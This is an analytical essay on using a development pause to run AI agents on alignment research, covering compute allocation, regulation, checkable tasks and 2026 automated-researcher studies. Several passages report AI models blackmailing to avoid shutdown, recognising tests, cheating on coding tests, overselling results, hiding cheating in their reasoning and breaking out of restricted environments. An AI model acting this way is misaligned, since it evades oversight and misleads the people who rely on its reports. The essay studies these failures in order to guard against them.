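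Later work has not settled the matter. Cunningham and colleagues call Whitfill and Wu's results inconclusive, and Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. A newer economic model, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), leaves the division of compute among its uses in AI research to future work.

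The best evidence would come from inside the companies. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute, and comparing their progress. Agents could replace the human labour to save money. A company could also ask its research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both, which would be cheaper still. A developer that expected to pause could run the experiment with agents on alignment projects beforehand.

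That would be especially useful because all of these estimates concern capability research. Alignment research may need less compute for each result, because many of its experiments use small models or test an existing model without training a new one. If so, a developer could run many agents before a shortage of compute for experiments slowed them down. But a small model that has learned to hide a goal may behave differently from a large one, so researchers will have to repeat the most important tests on the best model they have. No one has estimated the net effect.

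### The split without a pause

AI 2027's compute forecast, published in April 2025, estimates how a leading company would divide its chips each year. The forecast's author, Romeo Dean, calls this division a best guess, not an informed forecast. The company in the scenario races ahead instead of pausing.

| Use | 2024 | 2026 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 20% | 22% |
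| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 4% |

The share for experiments grows almost ninefold over the period, while the share for agents never goes above 6%. Dean's reason, which matches the formula's result for complements, is that by 2027 the company has plenty of research labour, and more agents would take chips from the experiments they need. Alignment gets only 3% to 5% of the internal work, which in 2026 comes to about 0.9% of the company's total compute.

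A pause would change these estimates more than any plausible adjustment to the elasticity. Suppose that a company with the 2026 split stopped its training runs and moved those chips to experiments, and moved the chips that had been generating training data to agents. Experiment compute would rise from 6% to 46% of the total, a nearly eightfold increase, and agent compute would rise sixfold, from 4% to 24%. Because both inputs grow by similar factors, whatever the elasticity, the formula gives between six and eight times as much research. The company could do this without taking any chips from its customers. If all of the research turned to alignment, alignment's share of compute would go from 0.9% to 70%. However, the formula assumes that doubling both inputs doubles the output, which Trammell's work on duplicated and sequential research gives reason to doubt.

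It is hard to establish how a real company would be dividing its compute when a pause began. For OpenAI in 2024, the forecast puts a tenth as much compute into experiments as into training runs. Whitfill and Wu, relying on a press report, put the ratio at a third. Epoch AI, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, estimated that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, a ratio of nine to one. Much of the disagreement must come from definitions, since Epoch AI counted any training that did not feed directly into a released model as an experiment. Still, an outsider estimating how many chips a pause would free at OpenAI would have to choose among ratios that differ by up to a factor of 90.

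The share that goes to running agents is even less certain. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on it from any company, but they quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. OpenAI did not give the starting share, so the new one might be anything from a fraction of 1% to most of the total.

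### Setting the shares by law

A company in a race has little reason to choose the split that would be best for alignment. In August 2026, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* tentatively proposed that the US government impose a split. The simplest option is a temporary pause in which companies may use their compute only to serve outside customers and must leave any remaining chips idle. Auditors could check this fairly easily, but it would rule out automated alignment research as well as capability research.

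The next option would require each company to use at least 70% of its compute for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes, or to donate the safety compute to outside safety organisations. That leaves at most 5% for everything else, including training stronger models. Auditors with the same access as a privileged employee would check the shares. Companies would also have to agree not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data from outside. Otherwise, a company could have a "customer" generate its training data and count that compute towards the 70%. For a company with the compute split that AI 2027 forecast for 2026, the rule would multiply alignment compute by about 28.

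This plan keeps the company's revenue largely intact, so the company could sustain it for much longer than a pause that gives most of the spare chips to agents. But it provides about a third as much alignment compute as the 70% in the example above. It also doesn't completely stop capability research. AI Futures Project assumes that findings from the safety research would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5% of compute on capabilities directly. The organization also sees a flaw in any fixed share, because most of the extra time comes while models are still fairly weak. Time is worth more later, when models are both more dangerous and more useful for safety research.

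A third option restricts the agents instead of the chips. Companies could use an AI model for research and development only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The rule would delay when an AI could sabotage research or align its successor to itself, and it would slow progress most when progress was fastest. But if the rule also covered safety research, a company could not use its newest model for alignment work during a six-month pause unless the model was already at least three months old when the pause began. AI Futures Project would prefer to exempt safety research if that didn't make the rule too complicated or too easy to evade.

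### Telling safety research from capability research

Exempting safety research or guaranteeing it a minimum share would require someone to decide what counts. AI Futures Project expects a regulator to find this very difficult, partly because the company knows far more about its own research than the regulator does. The larger problem is that much of the research is both safety research and product development. A method that makes a coding agent stop cheating on its tests also makes it a better coding agent. Training a model to report its uncertainty honestly makes it safer and more useful to customers. A company under pressure could therefore describe a good deal of ordinary product development as alignment research, and the description would be partly accurate.

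Requiring publication would make it less important to distinguish safety research from capability research. If a company has to publish all the code and results from its safety compute, it has little reason to do capability research there, because it would pay the full price of the chips and its competitors would benefit as much as it did. Outsiders could also see what the company did and would easily notice flagrant violations. Auditors would then have to check that the work is public, which is much simpler than judging its purpose.

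The blog Planned Obsolescence describes what outsiders face without such openness. Its author, who works at METR, had spent months on a report about the risk of losing control of AI at the leading companies. METR had to decide in advance what it wanted to know and justify each question. The companies' lawyers and press staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a small group at METR could see and discuss them. A friend of the author compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owner whether they know of any unlocked doors. The blog contrasts this with the international deal in AI 2040's Plan A, which would open up all AI research, not only safety research. Scientists could then discover risks they had not known to ask about and check directly whether a company was following the rules.

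Openness on that scale would destroy enormously valuable intellectual property, and the author concedes that it would also require the United States to give up much of its lead over China. AI Futures Project therefore limits its domestic proposal to safety research. Even then, a company that must publish its experiments may avoid using its best code and methods in them, because competitors would see those too. The safety research would then be done on systems unlike the ones that matter. The proposal allows approved redactions, for example of code that would reveal a model's architecture, and lets researchers appeal for more. It also starts with a minimum of around 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies used all of it for capabilities. The minimum would rise to 25% only after the rules seemed to be producing safety research without too much capability progress.

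These precautions are sensible, but publication removes only the company's private incentive. A useful capability finding would still speed up everyone who read it, including developers in countries that had not adopted the rule. This matters a great deal to a company pausing alone, as in the Plan C roadmap, because the pause depends on the company's lead and its rivals would use the finding to catch up. Such a company might do better with the alternative that AI Futures Project considers competitive, in which auditors inspect the safety research privately and estimate how much it would improve the company's models.

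### Turning the chips back

A company still has its chips after a pause, however it used them in the meantime. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that this can make a pause dangerous. Under Plan A, countries halt progress in AI software around 2030 but keep building chips, so the world has about 100 times as much compute by 2033 and 10,000 times as much by 2040. If the deal collapsed, all of that compute could go into making AI more capable. AI Futures Project estimates that an intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly build better AIs, would go about five times as fast with each tenfold increase in compute. An explosion that would have taken a year could then take about two weeks in 2033, or less than a day in 2040.

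Software methods that nobody is allowed to use yet add to the danger, because researchers keep finding better ones during the pause and a country that broke the deal could adopt them all at once. Forethought leans towards the opposite policy of stopping chip production and letting software improve slowly. It isn't sure this is safer, since adding compute may be a safer way to gain capability than adopting new kinds of model whose reasoning people can't read. But a government can build more chips later if it needs them, whereas it would struggle to persuade anyone to destroy existing ones.

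The objection is much weaker for a short pause by one company. If its fleet grew fourfold a year, it would double in six months, and by the same rule an intelligence explosion would be about 1.6 times as fast. AI Futures Project also considers the problem less important for a domestic slowdown than for an international one. But the company could still easily switch back to capability research. After spending six months building a system in which agents propose, run and report experiments, it would have most of what it needs to automate that research. It could redirect the agents in an afternoon, and it would have a strong reason to do so if it learned that a rival was about to overtake it.

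### What developers have done

The best-known commitment of compute to alignment is OpenAI's 2023 promise to its Superalignment team. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, so the promise covered a shrinking share of its total compute as the company bought more chips. In May 2024, after Leike and Sutskever had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved the team, Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised compute and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

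The pauses in 2026 had a different purpose from the pause in the plan. In August, after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped part of its training of new models for two weeks while it tightened security. Constantin reported that Anthropic saw no need for a pause at the time. At the end of the month, however, Anthropic disclosed that it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks and halted cybersecurity evaluations by outside groups.

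OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. This time it stopped other training, evaluation and inference with tool use for its most capable models. Automated alignment researchers need tools to run code and start experiments, so this pause would have shut down the workforce that the plan relies on. A company that pauses because it no longer trusts its agents to stay inside their restricted environments can hardly run thousands more of them.

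The pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI resumed both reinforcement learning (training by reward) and internal use of its frontier models on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before restarting, it made one exception that resembles the plan on a small scale, having teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them move between systems and reach the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws before training resumed. One of their discoveries was a weakness in Brotli, a widely used compression tool, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). This was security research, not alignment research, but it shows that a developer can stop training and still use its agents for safety work.

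Neither newspaper reported that OpenAI had moved the idle training chips to alignment. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published in November, says the company pauses internal training or holds back models when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. It describes stronger containment, wider monitoring and safety reviews before a model moves to the next stage. These are reasons to delay a model, but they don't commit OpenAI to using the delay for a large research effort.

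Outsiders would also have trouble checking such a commitment. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI gave Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire what it called "deep access" to its internal models and systems. Their assignments include testing whether models could covertly work against their developers and assessing the monitoring of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. ITPro lists no assignment to check how OpenAI divides its compute. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how much of their research spending goes to people, to experiments and to running AI. They want these figures to help forecast an intelligence explosion, but the same figures would show whether a company had given alignment the share of its chips it promised.

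## Choosing alignment tasks whose results can be checked

AI agents can produce far more alignment research than people can read, so the plan favours tasks where a test or a proof can separate good results from bad ones. Leike told AXRP that he expects AI to take over one type of task at a time across a whole team, rather than replace researchers one by one. He thought AI would have to do at least 99% of the tasks for a very large gain in output. The tasks whose results nobody can check are likely to be the last ones left to people, so they may limit how much output grows.

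### Sorting the tasks

In 2024 Leike proposed placing research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear success criteria that experts agree on. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the answer.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, a paper by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, adds hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks as a further class. Human judgement is systematically wrong on these tasks, so a reviewer's approval doesn't show that the answer is correct. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through a medium called the aether, although they had no good evidence for it, and they eventually corrected the mistake through experiments. Other fuzzy tasks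 are easy to judge. People would struggle to define exactly what makes a picture show a bus, but they rarely misidentify one.

Carlsmith sorts research by how people can check it. They can check some of it with experiments, such as testing a hypothesis's predictions about a model, and some with formal methods, such as checking a mathematical proof. In what he calls conceptual research, neither is available when people need the answer, so they can only think and argue about it. His examples outside AI are philosophy, forecasting the distant future and some political debates, where experts have a much weaker record of reaching agreement. Einstein's relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it doesn't count as conceptual research in this sense because physicists could test its predictions.

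A task can also move between classes. Research on deceptive behaviour in AI, for example, was mostly theoretical until models became capable enough to experiment on.

These divisions are less clear in practice. An agent that searches for a model's failures, an apparently crisp task, has to use judgement to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the scenario and how to interpret the model's response. A manager who gives all the crisp work to agents therefore can't reserve all the judgement for people.

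The table below sorts eight tasks into these classes. The speeds are rough guesses for one round of checking, mostly on small models.

| Task | How people check it | How fast | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training away a measured failure | Count how often the failure occurs before and after | Hours to days | Failures in situations outside the test, or a model that recognises the test |
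| Training a strong model from a weak one's labels | Compare its answers with correct labels | Hours to days | Whether the method works when nobody has correct labels |
| Building test environments | Try them on models known to have the fault and models known to lack it | Hours to days | Whether the behaviour matches what models do in real use |
| Interpretability with a known answer | Plant a goal in a model and see whether the method finds it | Days | Whether goals that arise by themselves look like planted ones |
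| Machine-checked proofs | Run a proof-checking program | Seconds to hours | Whether the theorem states what people actually need |
| Inventing a new measure of alignment | Compare it with older measures and ask experts | Weeks | Whether it measures the right thing in more capable models |
| Judging whether a result applies to a stronger model | Argue from theory and from trends across existing models | Weeks, or not until the stronger model exists | Changes that appear only in the stronger model |
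| Combining evidence into a safety assessment | Have experts review the whole case | Weeks to months | Assumptions that many of the studies share |

Developers already do much of the work in the upper rows. Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, reports that many models of early 2025 would blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid being shut down. Anthropic wrote training examples and reward data for such situations, and from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onward the measured rate of this kind of misbehaviour was essentially zero. Some models had shown early signs of recognising tests, so the improvement might not have been real. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed a dataset that it found had caused much of this awareness. The model became less aware of tests and also behaved better, so Leike's best guess is that awareness played a fairly minor part in the improvement. This evidence is encouraging,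 but it covers only one generation of models, and a developer would have to repeat the check for each new one.

Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, usually have no known answer to check their findings against. They can create one by training a model to pursue a secret goal and asking a separate team to find it. Carlsmith cites a 2025 study of this kind by Marks and colleagues as an example of work that experiments can check.

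### Four questions for a research manager

Before assigning a problem to thousands of agents, a manager could ask:

1. Is there a score that the agent cannot alter?
2. Is there a held-out test?
3. How long does a trial take?
4. Does the score follow the property that matters?

An agent that can edit the test code or read the answer key may raise its score without doing the research, which is a form of reward hacking. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* cites an Anthropic report that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default on coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. The scoring program should therefore run on a machine that the agents can't reach. If a human or AI judge assigns the score, this isn't enough, because an agent can still influence the judge through how it describes its work. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned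 to me*, Greenblatt says that current AIs often oversell their results and play down problems, mostly on larger tasks and tasks that are hard to check automatically.

A held-out test is one that the researcher never sees while developing a method. It matters more for agents than for people because agents make so many attempts. Suppose 1,000 worthless methods each have a 1% chance of passing a test by luck. About ten will pass, and an agent that reports only its successes will report those ten. If those ten then take a second, independent test with the same odds, the expected number that pass is 0.1. But each time agents learn how they did on the second test, they can adjust their methods to it, so the manager should rarely let them use it.

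Shorter trials let agents learn from results more often. A six-month pause would allow about 2,000 rounds of two-hour trials, but only eight rounds of three-week trials. Many alignment experiments are small enough to be quick, but Carlsmith warns that this would change if scheming began in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Researchers would then have to repeat that stage in different ways to find out how to prevent scheming.

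The hardest of the four questions is whether the score tracks the right property. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) describes a trade-off between safe tests and direct ones. A drug company can safely test a compound in a petri dish, but it has to give the compound to patients to learn whether it cures anyone. A company that wants an AI to make money can let it trade with pretend money, then with a small real account, and still measure something quite close to what it wants. The most direct test of a superintelligence's alignment would be to release it and see whether a catastrophe followed. Alignment researchers have to use safer tests instead, and the scores on those tests may stop tracking alignment once agents work hard to raise them.

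Carlsmith cites a clear case from 2025, in which Baker and colleagues trained models against bad intentions that appeared in the models' written reasoning. The training hid the cheating without removing it. A manager who scored agents on how seldom bad intentions appeared would have seen what looked like excellent progress. One precaution is to keep a second measure of the same property, in this case the rate of actual cheating, and check that it improves too.

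#### A suitable task

Consider the problem of training a strong model from a weak model's labels. It imitates a future in which people must supervise AIs that know more than they do. The strong model learns from a weaker one that makes mistakes, and researchers measure how much of its full ability it still acquires. The usual score is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (score with weak labels − weak model's score) / (score with correct labels − weak model's score)

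Suppose the weak model answers 60% of questions correctly, and the strong model answers 90% correctly after training on correct labels. If the strong model reaches 75% when trained on the weak model's labels instead, it recovers 15 of the 30 percentage points between those two scores, so its PGR is 0.5.

The developer can keep the correct labels on a separate server, so the agent can't alter the score. It can also hold out whole subjects, for example by letting agents develop a method on chemistry questions and testing it on law. A trial with small models should take hours. The score only partly measures the property of interest, because a weak model's mistakes may differ from a person's and the experiment always has correct labels somewhere, while the real problem doesn't. These advantages still make the task a sensible one for agents, provided that people decide how far to trust the method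 on stronger models. Anthropic gave agents this problem in 2026.

#### An unsuitable task

Now suppose the manager asks agents whether a training method that stops the current model from deceiving people will also work on its successor. Their answers can't be scored on a held-out test, because the successor doesn't exist and the developer has paused to avoid training it. A reviewer would have to judge each report on its argument, so an agent could win approval by writing persuasively even if its prediction was false.

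Part of the question can still become a checkable task. The developer has older models, so it can show agents how several training methods worked on two earlier generations and ask them to predict how the same methods worked on a third. If the agents haven't seen the third generation's results, the developer can score their predictions the same day. Predicting how the methods will work on a model more capable than the current one would still require judgement, but the manager would know how well the agents had predicted smaller steps.

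Leike suggests a related remedy for areas without a measure of success. Researchers write detailed criteria for good work, let agents optimise against them, see how the agents exploit the gaps, and revise the criteria until they are hard to game. This will probably work best where a person can recognise a bad result on sight. Revisions won't fix a gap that all the reviewers miss.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

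The plan rests on Leike's premise that judging research is often easier than producing it. He repeated this to 80,000 Hours in 2023 as one of his reasons for optimism. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* offers everyday examples that support the premise. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check. Engineers might need years to write the software behind Instagram, but anyone can quickly tell whether the site works.

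In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike relies on AI to help check large pieces of work. People are bad at finding all the bugs in a large program, but if a second model points to a possible bug, deciding whether it is real is much easier than finding it.

A reviewer can confirm and fix every bug that a model reports and still not know whether the program is safe, because the model may have missed a bug or withheld it. Much of alignment research has the same problem. One transcript may be enough to show that a model sometimes lies, but no number of honest transcripts proves that it never will.

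How easily a result can be checked also depends on what the producer supplies with it. It is easy to multiply two very large prime numbers, but someone who sees only the product would find it extremely hard to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. If the producer also supplies the two primes, the check is easy. A developer can likewise require agents to submit their code, data and failed attempts with every result, and reject work that reviewers can't follow. It would lose some good research this way, but with so many agents it could accept the loss.

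Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, doubts that people can delegate so easily. He was responding to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who, on Wentworth's reading, thinks solutions are generally easy to check. Wentworth believes that if you research almost any ordinary household product in depth, such as a keyboard, desk or refrigerator, you will find faults that make your life worse and that would have been worth paying to avoid. Buyers don't know to look for these faults, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He expects alignment work delegated to AI to have unnoticed faults too, because people don't understand what they want well enough to know what to examine.

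A reply under the essay extends the point to software. Formal verification tools can prove that a program meets its specification, but writing a correct specification can take as much work as writing the program. The machine-checked proofs in the table have the same limitation. Researchers could prove that a model satisfies some definition of honesty without showing that the definition is a good one.

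The analogy with shopping has limits. Someone buying a refrigerator may spend an hour on the choice, whereas a developer could spend thousands of agent-hours examining one important result. A refrigerator with hidden faults still keeps food cold, and much imperfect alignment research would also be useful. But extra effort helps only if the examiners know what would count as a fault. Wentworth's objection is therefore strong for new measures of alignment but weak for a coding model's cheating rate, where people know quite well what they want. He does not expect AI to do most alignment work successfully, but he gives it a significant chance.

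Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, is more pessimistic. He argues that people could not verify an AI's proposals for any action large enough to remove the danger from AI, and he counts contributions to alignment research among such proposals. The book's chapter on AI companies' alignment plans is titled "An Alchemy, Not a Science" (*Resources for Chapter 11*, online supplement). If the field is as immature as that title suggests, reviewers lack the theory they need to tell a sound method from one that will fail in a more capable model.

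This objection is strongest when a single piece of work must be right the first time and its author may be trying to deceive. An author who understands the reviewers can put the flaw where they are least likely to look. The objection is much weaker against a modest experimental result that other agents can repeat and that does little harm if false. Most individual results during a pause would be of this kind. But the pause ends with a decision to train a stronger model, for which the developer has to rely on a safety assessment it can't test in advance. Carlsmith similarly contrasts capabilities research, where a company can rerun an experiment spoiled by an error, with safety research, where there may be no second attempt after an error in the argument that a model is safe.

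Leike's claim thus holds for crisp tasks and for confirming particular faults, but it is doubtful for showing that faults are absent and for work whose aims people can't yet specify. His later report, *Alignment is not solved*, is consistent with this. It says that Anthropic's team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks despite working on them for a good part of 2025, and that the team doesn't really know why. Leike suggests that agents with poor judgement about which ideas are interesting could try a great many, discard most of the findings and repeat the best ones several times. He adds that such judgement takes up only a very small fraction of his team's research time. It could still hold up the whole project if only people can supply it.

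### Doing the checkable research first

To address this difficulty, Carlsmith proposes that agents start with empirical work, which people can check fairly well. Much of this work would aim to find better ways of evaluating other research, which the developer could then use to automate conceptual work.

A developer could test methods of review in a field where experts know the right answers and the reviewers don't. Carlsmith's example is string theory, a highly mathematical branch of physics. The developer could keep recent string-theory results out of a model's training data, then ask physicists from other specialties to reproduce those results with the model's help, using various methods of review. Since the results already exist, the developer would learn which methods lead non-experts to the right answers. Agents could invent new methods and run the same test on each.

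Conceptual work is harder to check because nobody has the answers. Carlsmith suggests starting with narrower questions. Analytic philosophers disagree about most big questions but agree reasonably well on whether an argument is good. Researchers could therefore plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments, find people who miss the errors, and test whether AI help lets those people catch them. For forecasting, they could train or select a model whose training data ends at a certain date and have it predict events that have since happened.

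Agents could also study whether good behaviour on problems people can judge carries over to problems they can't. Suppose people can grade physics problems at levels one and two but not at level three. Researchers would train a model on level one, test it on level two, and treat success there as evidence about level three. The evidence is worthless if the model is scheming, since it could behave well only at the levels people can grade. For this reason, Carlsmith gives particular weight to early research on detecting and preventing scheming.

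The order aims to automate conceptual research without doing much of it first, which may look circular. Carlsmith replies that people might build an AI able to do physics without doing a lot of physics themselves. He is cautiously optimistic that the step to an AI that can do all of alignment research needs no major conceptual advance, but concedes it might. Even if he is right, someone has to combine the experimental evidence into an argument that this AI is safe to rely on, which is partly conceptual work. The order therefore makes the step smaller but doesn't eliminate it. Checkable research is also useful if that step fails, because it can produce evidence of danger that a developer could use to justify a longer pause.

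### An illustrative six-month pause

The following schedule is an illustration, not a proposal from any developer or from Carlsmith. It assumes 26 weeks, with two weeks of preparation followed by eight three-week rounds.

| Weeks | What the agents do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Build test environments and repeat older experiments with known results | Choose the scores and lock away the held-out tests |
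| 3–11 | Train away measured failures, improve training from weak labels, search for planted goals, write proofs | Read the best results and a random sample, and retire scores that agents have learned to game |
| 12–17 | Invent and test methods of reviewing research, using planted errors and hidden answers | Act as the reviewers, without knowing the answers |
| 18–23 | Repeat the main results on the developer's best model, then propose new measures and predictions about stronger models | Judge the proposals with the review methods that worked |
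| 24–26 | Search for flaws in the draft safety assessment | Write the assessment and decide what to do next |

The early weeks go to tasks with a score because researchers have time to read only a small fraction of the results. Suppose the developer runs 100,000 agents for eight rounds and each produces one result per round, for 800,000 results in all. Fifty researchers, each examining two results every working day, would get through about 13,000 in six months. Automatic scores and AI reviewers would have to filter the other 98%, so most of the agents' work should be on problems where that filtering can be trusted.

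Weeks 12 to 17 are the most likely to change the plan. If reviewers with AI help still miss most of the planted errors, the developer has no good reason to trust the same methods to check new measures of alignment or predictions about stronger models. It could leave those tasks to its own researchers and keep the agents on scored problems, but the researchers could do only a small part of the conceptual work before week 26. The developer would then have to either extend the pause and lose more of its lead, or train the next model relying on a safety assessment that it had little ability to check.

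## Running agents on problems that have a score

In 2026, Anthropic twice gave agents alignment problems where a computer could score every attempt. In April, the agents looked for ways to train a strong model from a weak model's labels. In August, they tried to remove ten known faults from small models. The agents outscored human researchers both times, but the researchers worked under quite different conditions.

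### Training a strong model from weak labels

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the April study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, used nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had to find training methods that brought out a strong student model's abilities despite the mistakes of its weak teacher. The teacher was an open model with half a billion parameters, and the student had four billion. The two models' main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people had preferred. The agents were scored on performance gap recovered (PGR), which runs from 0, the teacher's own level, to 1, the student's level when trained on correct labels.

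Each agent had its own sandbox (an isolated computing environment) where it could propose methods, write code and train models. A training run took less than two hours. The agents posted their findings to a shared forum and could reuse each other's code. The researchers kept the correct labels on a separate server, which returned a score whenever an agent submitted predictions.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. This took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

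The agents were not obviously cheaper than people. Two researchers working eight hours a day for seven days put in 112 hours, which would cost about $17,000 at the $150 an hour Anthropic paid people in its August study. The agents achieved far more for a similar sum, but they had seven times as many hours. They were also free to invent methods, while the researchers tuned existing ones.

One of the agents' simpler methods trained the student first on the half of the examples about which the teacher was most confident, and then, with smaller adjustments, on all of them. It scored 0.68. A more elaborate method scored 0.93. It searched the student's internal activity for a pattern that seemed to separate right answers from wrong ones, and gave the teacher's label more weight when the pattern agreed with it. It then trained the student to give confident verdicts that stayed the same when the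 two replies swapped places. Wen and colleagues could follow all of the methods, and spent far less time understanding and checking them than they would have spent inventing them. This supports Leike's premise that judging research is easier than producing it, at least for problems with a score.

#### Why varied starting points helped and a fixed workflow hurt

The researchers gave each of the nine agents a different and deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or changing how much weight each training example gets. This prevented much of the repetition they saw when they ran nine agents without directions. Most of those agents soon settled on a few similar ideas, mainly self-training, in which the student learns from its own predictions. They also made slower progress and ended with a lower score, though it was still almost three times the human score.

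More detailed guidance did not help. When the researchers had Claude write a long list of specific ideas in advance, the list also leaned towards self-training. Many ideas that sounded well founded did not work, and agents committed to them wasted compute that they would otherwise have moved elsewhere after the first bad results.

A fixed workflow hurt results for a similar reason. In early versions, every agent had to propose an idea, plan it, write the code, run a quick test, train in full and analyse the results, in that order. If an idea rested on a false assumption, the agent found out only after completing the whole sequence. Agents without a prescribed order tested doubtful assumptions first with a small experiment, and trained in full only if the assumptions held. Wen and colleagues noticed this pattern over many development runs but did not confirm it in a full-scale comparison.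 The evidence for varied starting points is also thin, since it comes from one team of nine in each condition.

#### Whether the methods worked elsewhere

The researchers then tested the two best methods on the new tasks of judging whether mathematics solutions and code were correct. They could adjust a method's settings but not the method itself. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, and the coding score was still twice the human result. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on coding worse. It relied heavily on the student's guesses before training, which were much less accurate for code.

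A trial with Anthropic's production training system was less successful. Wen and colleagues used a method from the study to train Claude Sonnet 4 to judge which replies were more helpful. Its score rose by half a percentage point, which could be due to chance. They suspect that they didn't use the model's full ability, because they asked it only for a one-letter verdict with no reasoning first.

Anthropic describes the method tested in production as the agents' most effective one, while Wen and colleagues identify it as a method that had scored 0.78. Their technical report is more specific, so it is probably right. If so, nobody has reported a production test of the method that scored 0.97.

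### Repairing known faults

A developer also has a list of faults it already knows how to measure. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an agent that starts from a single example of bad behaviour. It invents similar requests, trains the model to handle them properly, and changes the mix of training data after each attempt. One of the faults was sycophancy, or agreeing with users who are wrong. After training, a model with seven billion parameters failed only 5.3% of the hardest sycophancy tests that the agent had written and kept out of training. On an established outside benchmark, its failure rate fell from 68% to 42%. The two tests may differ in difficulty, but the size of the gap between 5.3% and 42% is a good reason not to rely on tests an agent wrote for itself. On a second model, the agent reduced sycophancy by only a little over two percentage points.

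In the August study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used benchmarks that other researchers had published. They chose ten faults: sycophancy, deception, power seeking, reward hacking, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, concealing uncertainty, obeying disguised harmful requests (jailbreaks) and obeying instructions hidden in a document (prompt injection). For each fault, they picked an open model with two to seven billion parameters that had plenty of room to improve.

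1. Four copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 survey the published research on the fault and write up each method as a short recipe.
2. Five agents, all copies of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, start work in parallel. Each reads the survey and the results so far, ranks a few possible methods and picks one.
3. The agent writes a short paper that explains the method and its data but contains no results. The system then freezes the paper, so the agent can't change its reasoning to fit the score.
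4. An AI monitor reads the code. It rejects any method that uses benchmark data, or that takes training data from the agent itself or from a larger model. A second monitor checks that the code does what the paper describes.
5. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one Nvidia H200 chip.
6. A separate program scores the trained model and posts the result, with the code, where all five agents can see it.
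7. The agent returns to step 2 in a fresh session, with notes on what it has already tried. The run ends after 48 hours, or sooner if the scores stop rising.
8. The researchers test the leading methods on a held-out benchmark, in simulated conversations and on larger models.

The ban on training data from larger models makes the problem harder but more relevant. Without the ban, an agent could fix the small model by training it to imitate Claude. A developer trying to align its most capable model couldn't do this, because there would be no better model to imitate.

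#### Scoring the methods

Each fault had three to five benchmarks that the agents tried to improve. For each benchmark *b*, the score was the share of the gap to perfection that a method closed:

closed(b) = (score(b) − baseline(b)) / (1 − baseline(b))

The baseline is the model's score before training, and 1 is a perfect score. A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap. This measure resembles the PGR but is more demanding, because its target is a perfect score rather than the score the same model gets when trained on correct labels.

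The agents' overall score was the geometric mean of these shares over the *n* benchmarks:

G = [closed(1) × closed(2) × … × closed(n)]^(1/n)

Suppose a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third. The ordinary average is 0.63, but the geometric mean is 0.43. If the method achieves nothing on the third benchmark, the ordinary average is still 0.6, while the geometric mean is zero. Under the geometric mean, an agent can't make up for neglecting one benchmark by doing very well on the others.

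This caution was warranted. When Chen and colleagues had a team work on a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. The same method closed only 2% of the gap on one of the two prompt-injection benchmarks the team never saw, and widened it by 12% on the other. In a similar experiment on jailbreaks, models could score well on a single benchmark by refusing almost everything. One model answered only 6% of harmless requests, and the researchers needed a separate check to reject such methods.

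#### What the agents achieved

According to Anthropic, the agents made progress on all ten faults, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap. For every fault, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger than those the agents had worked on.

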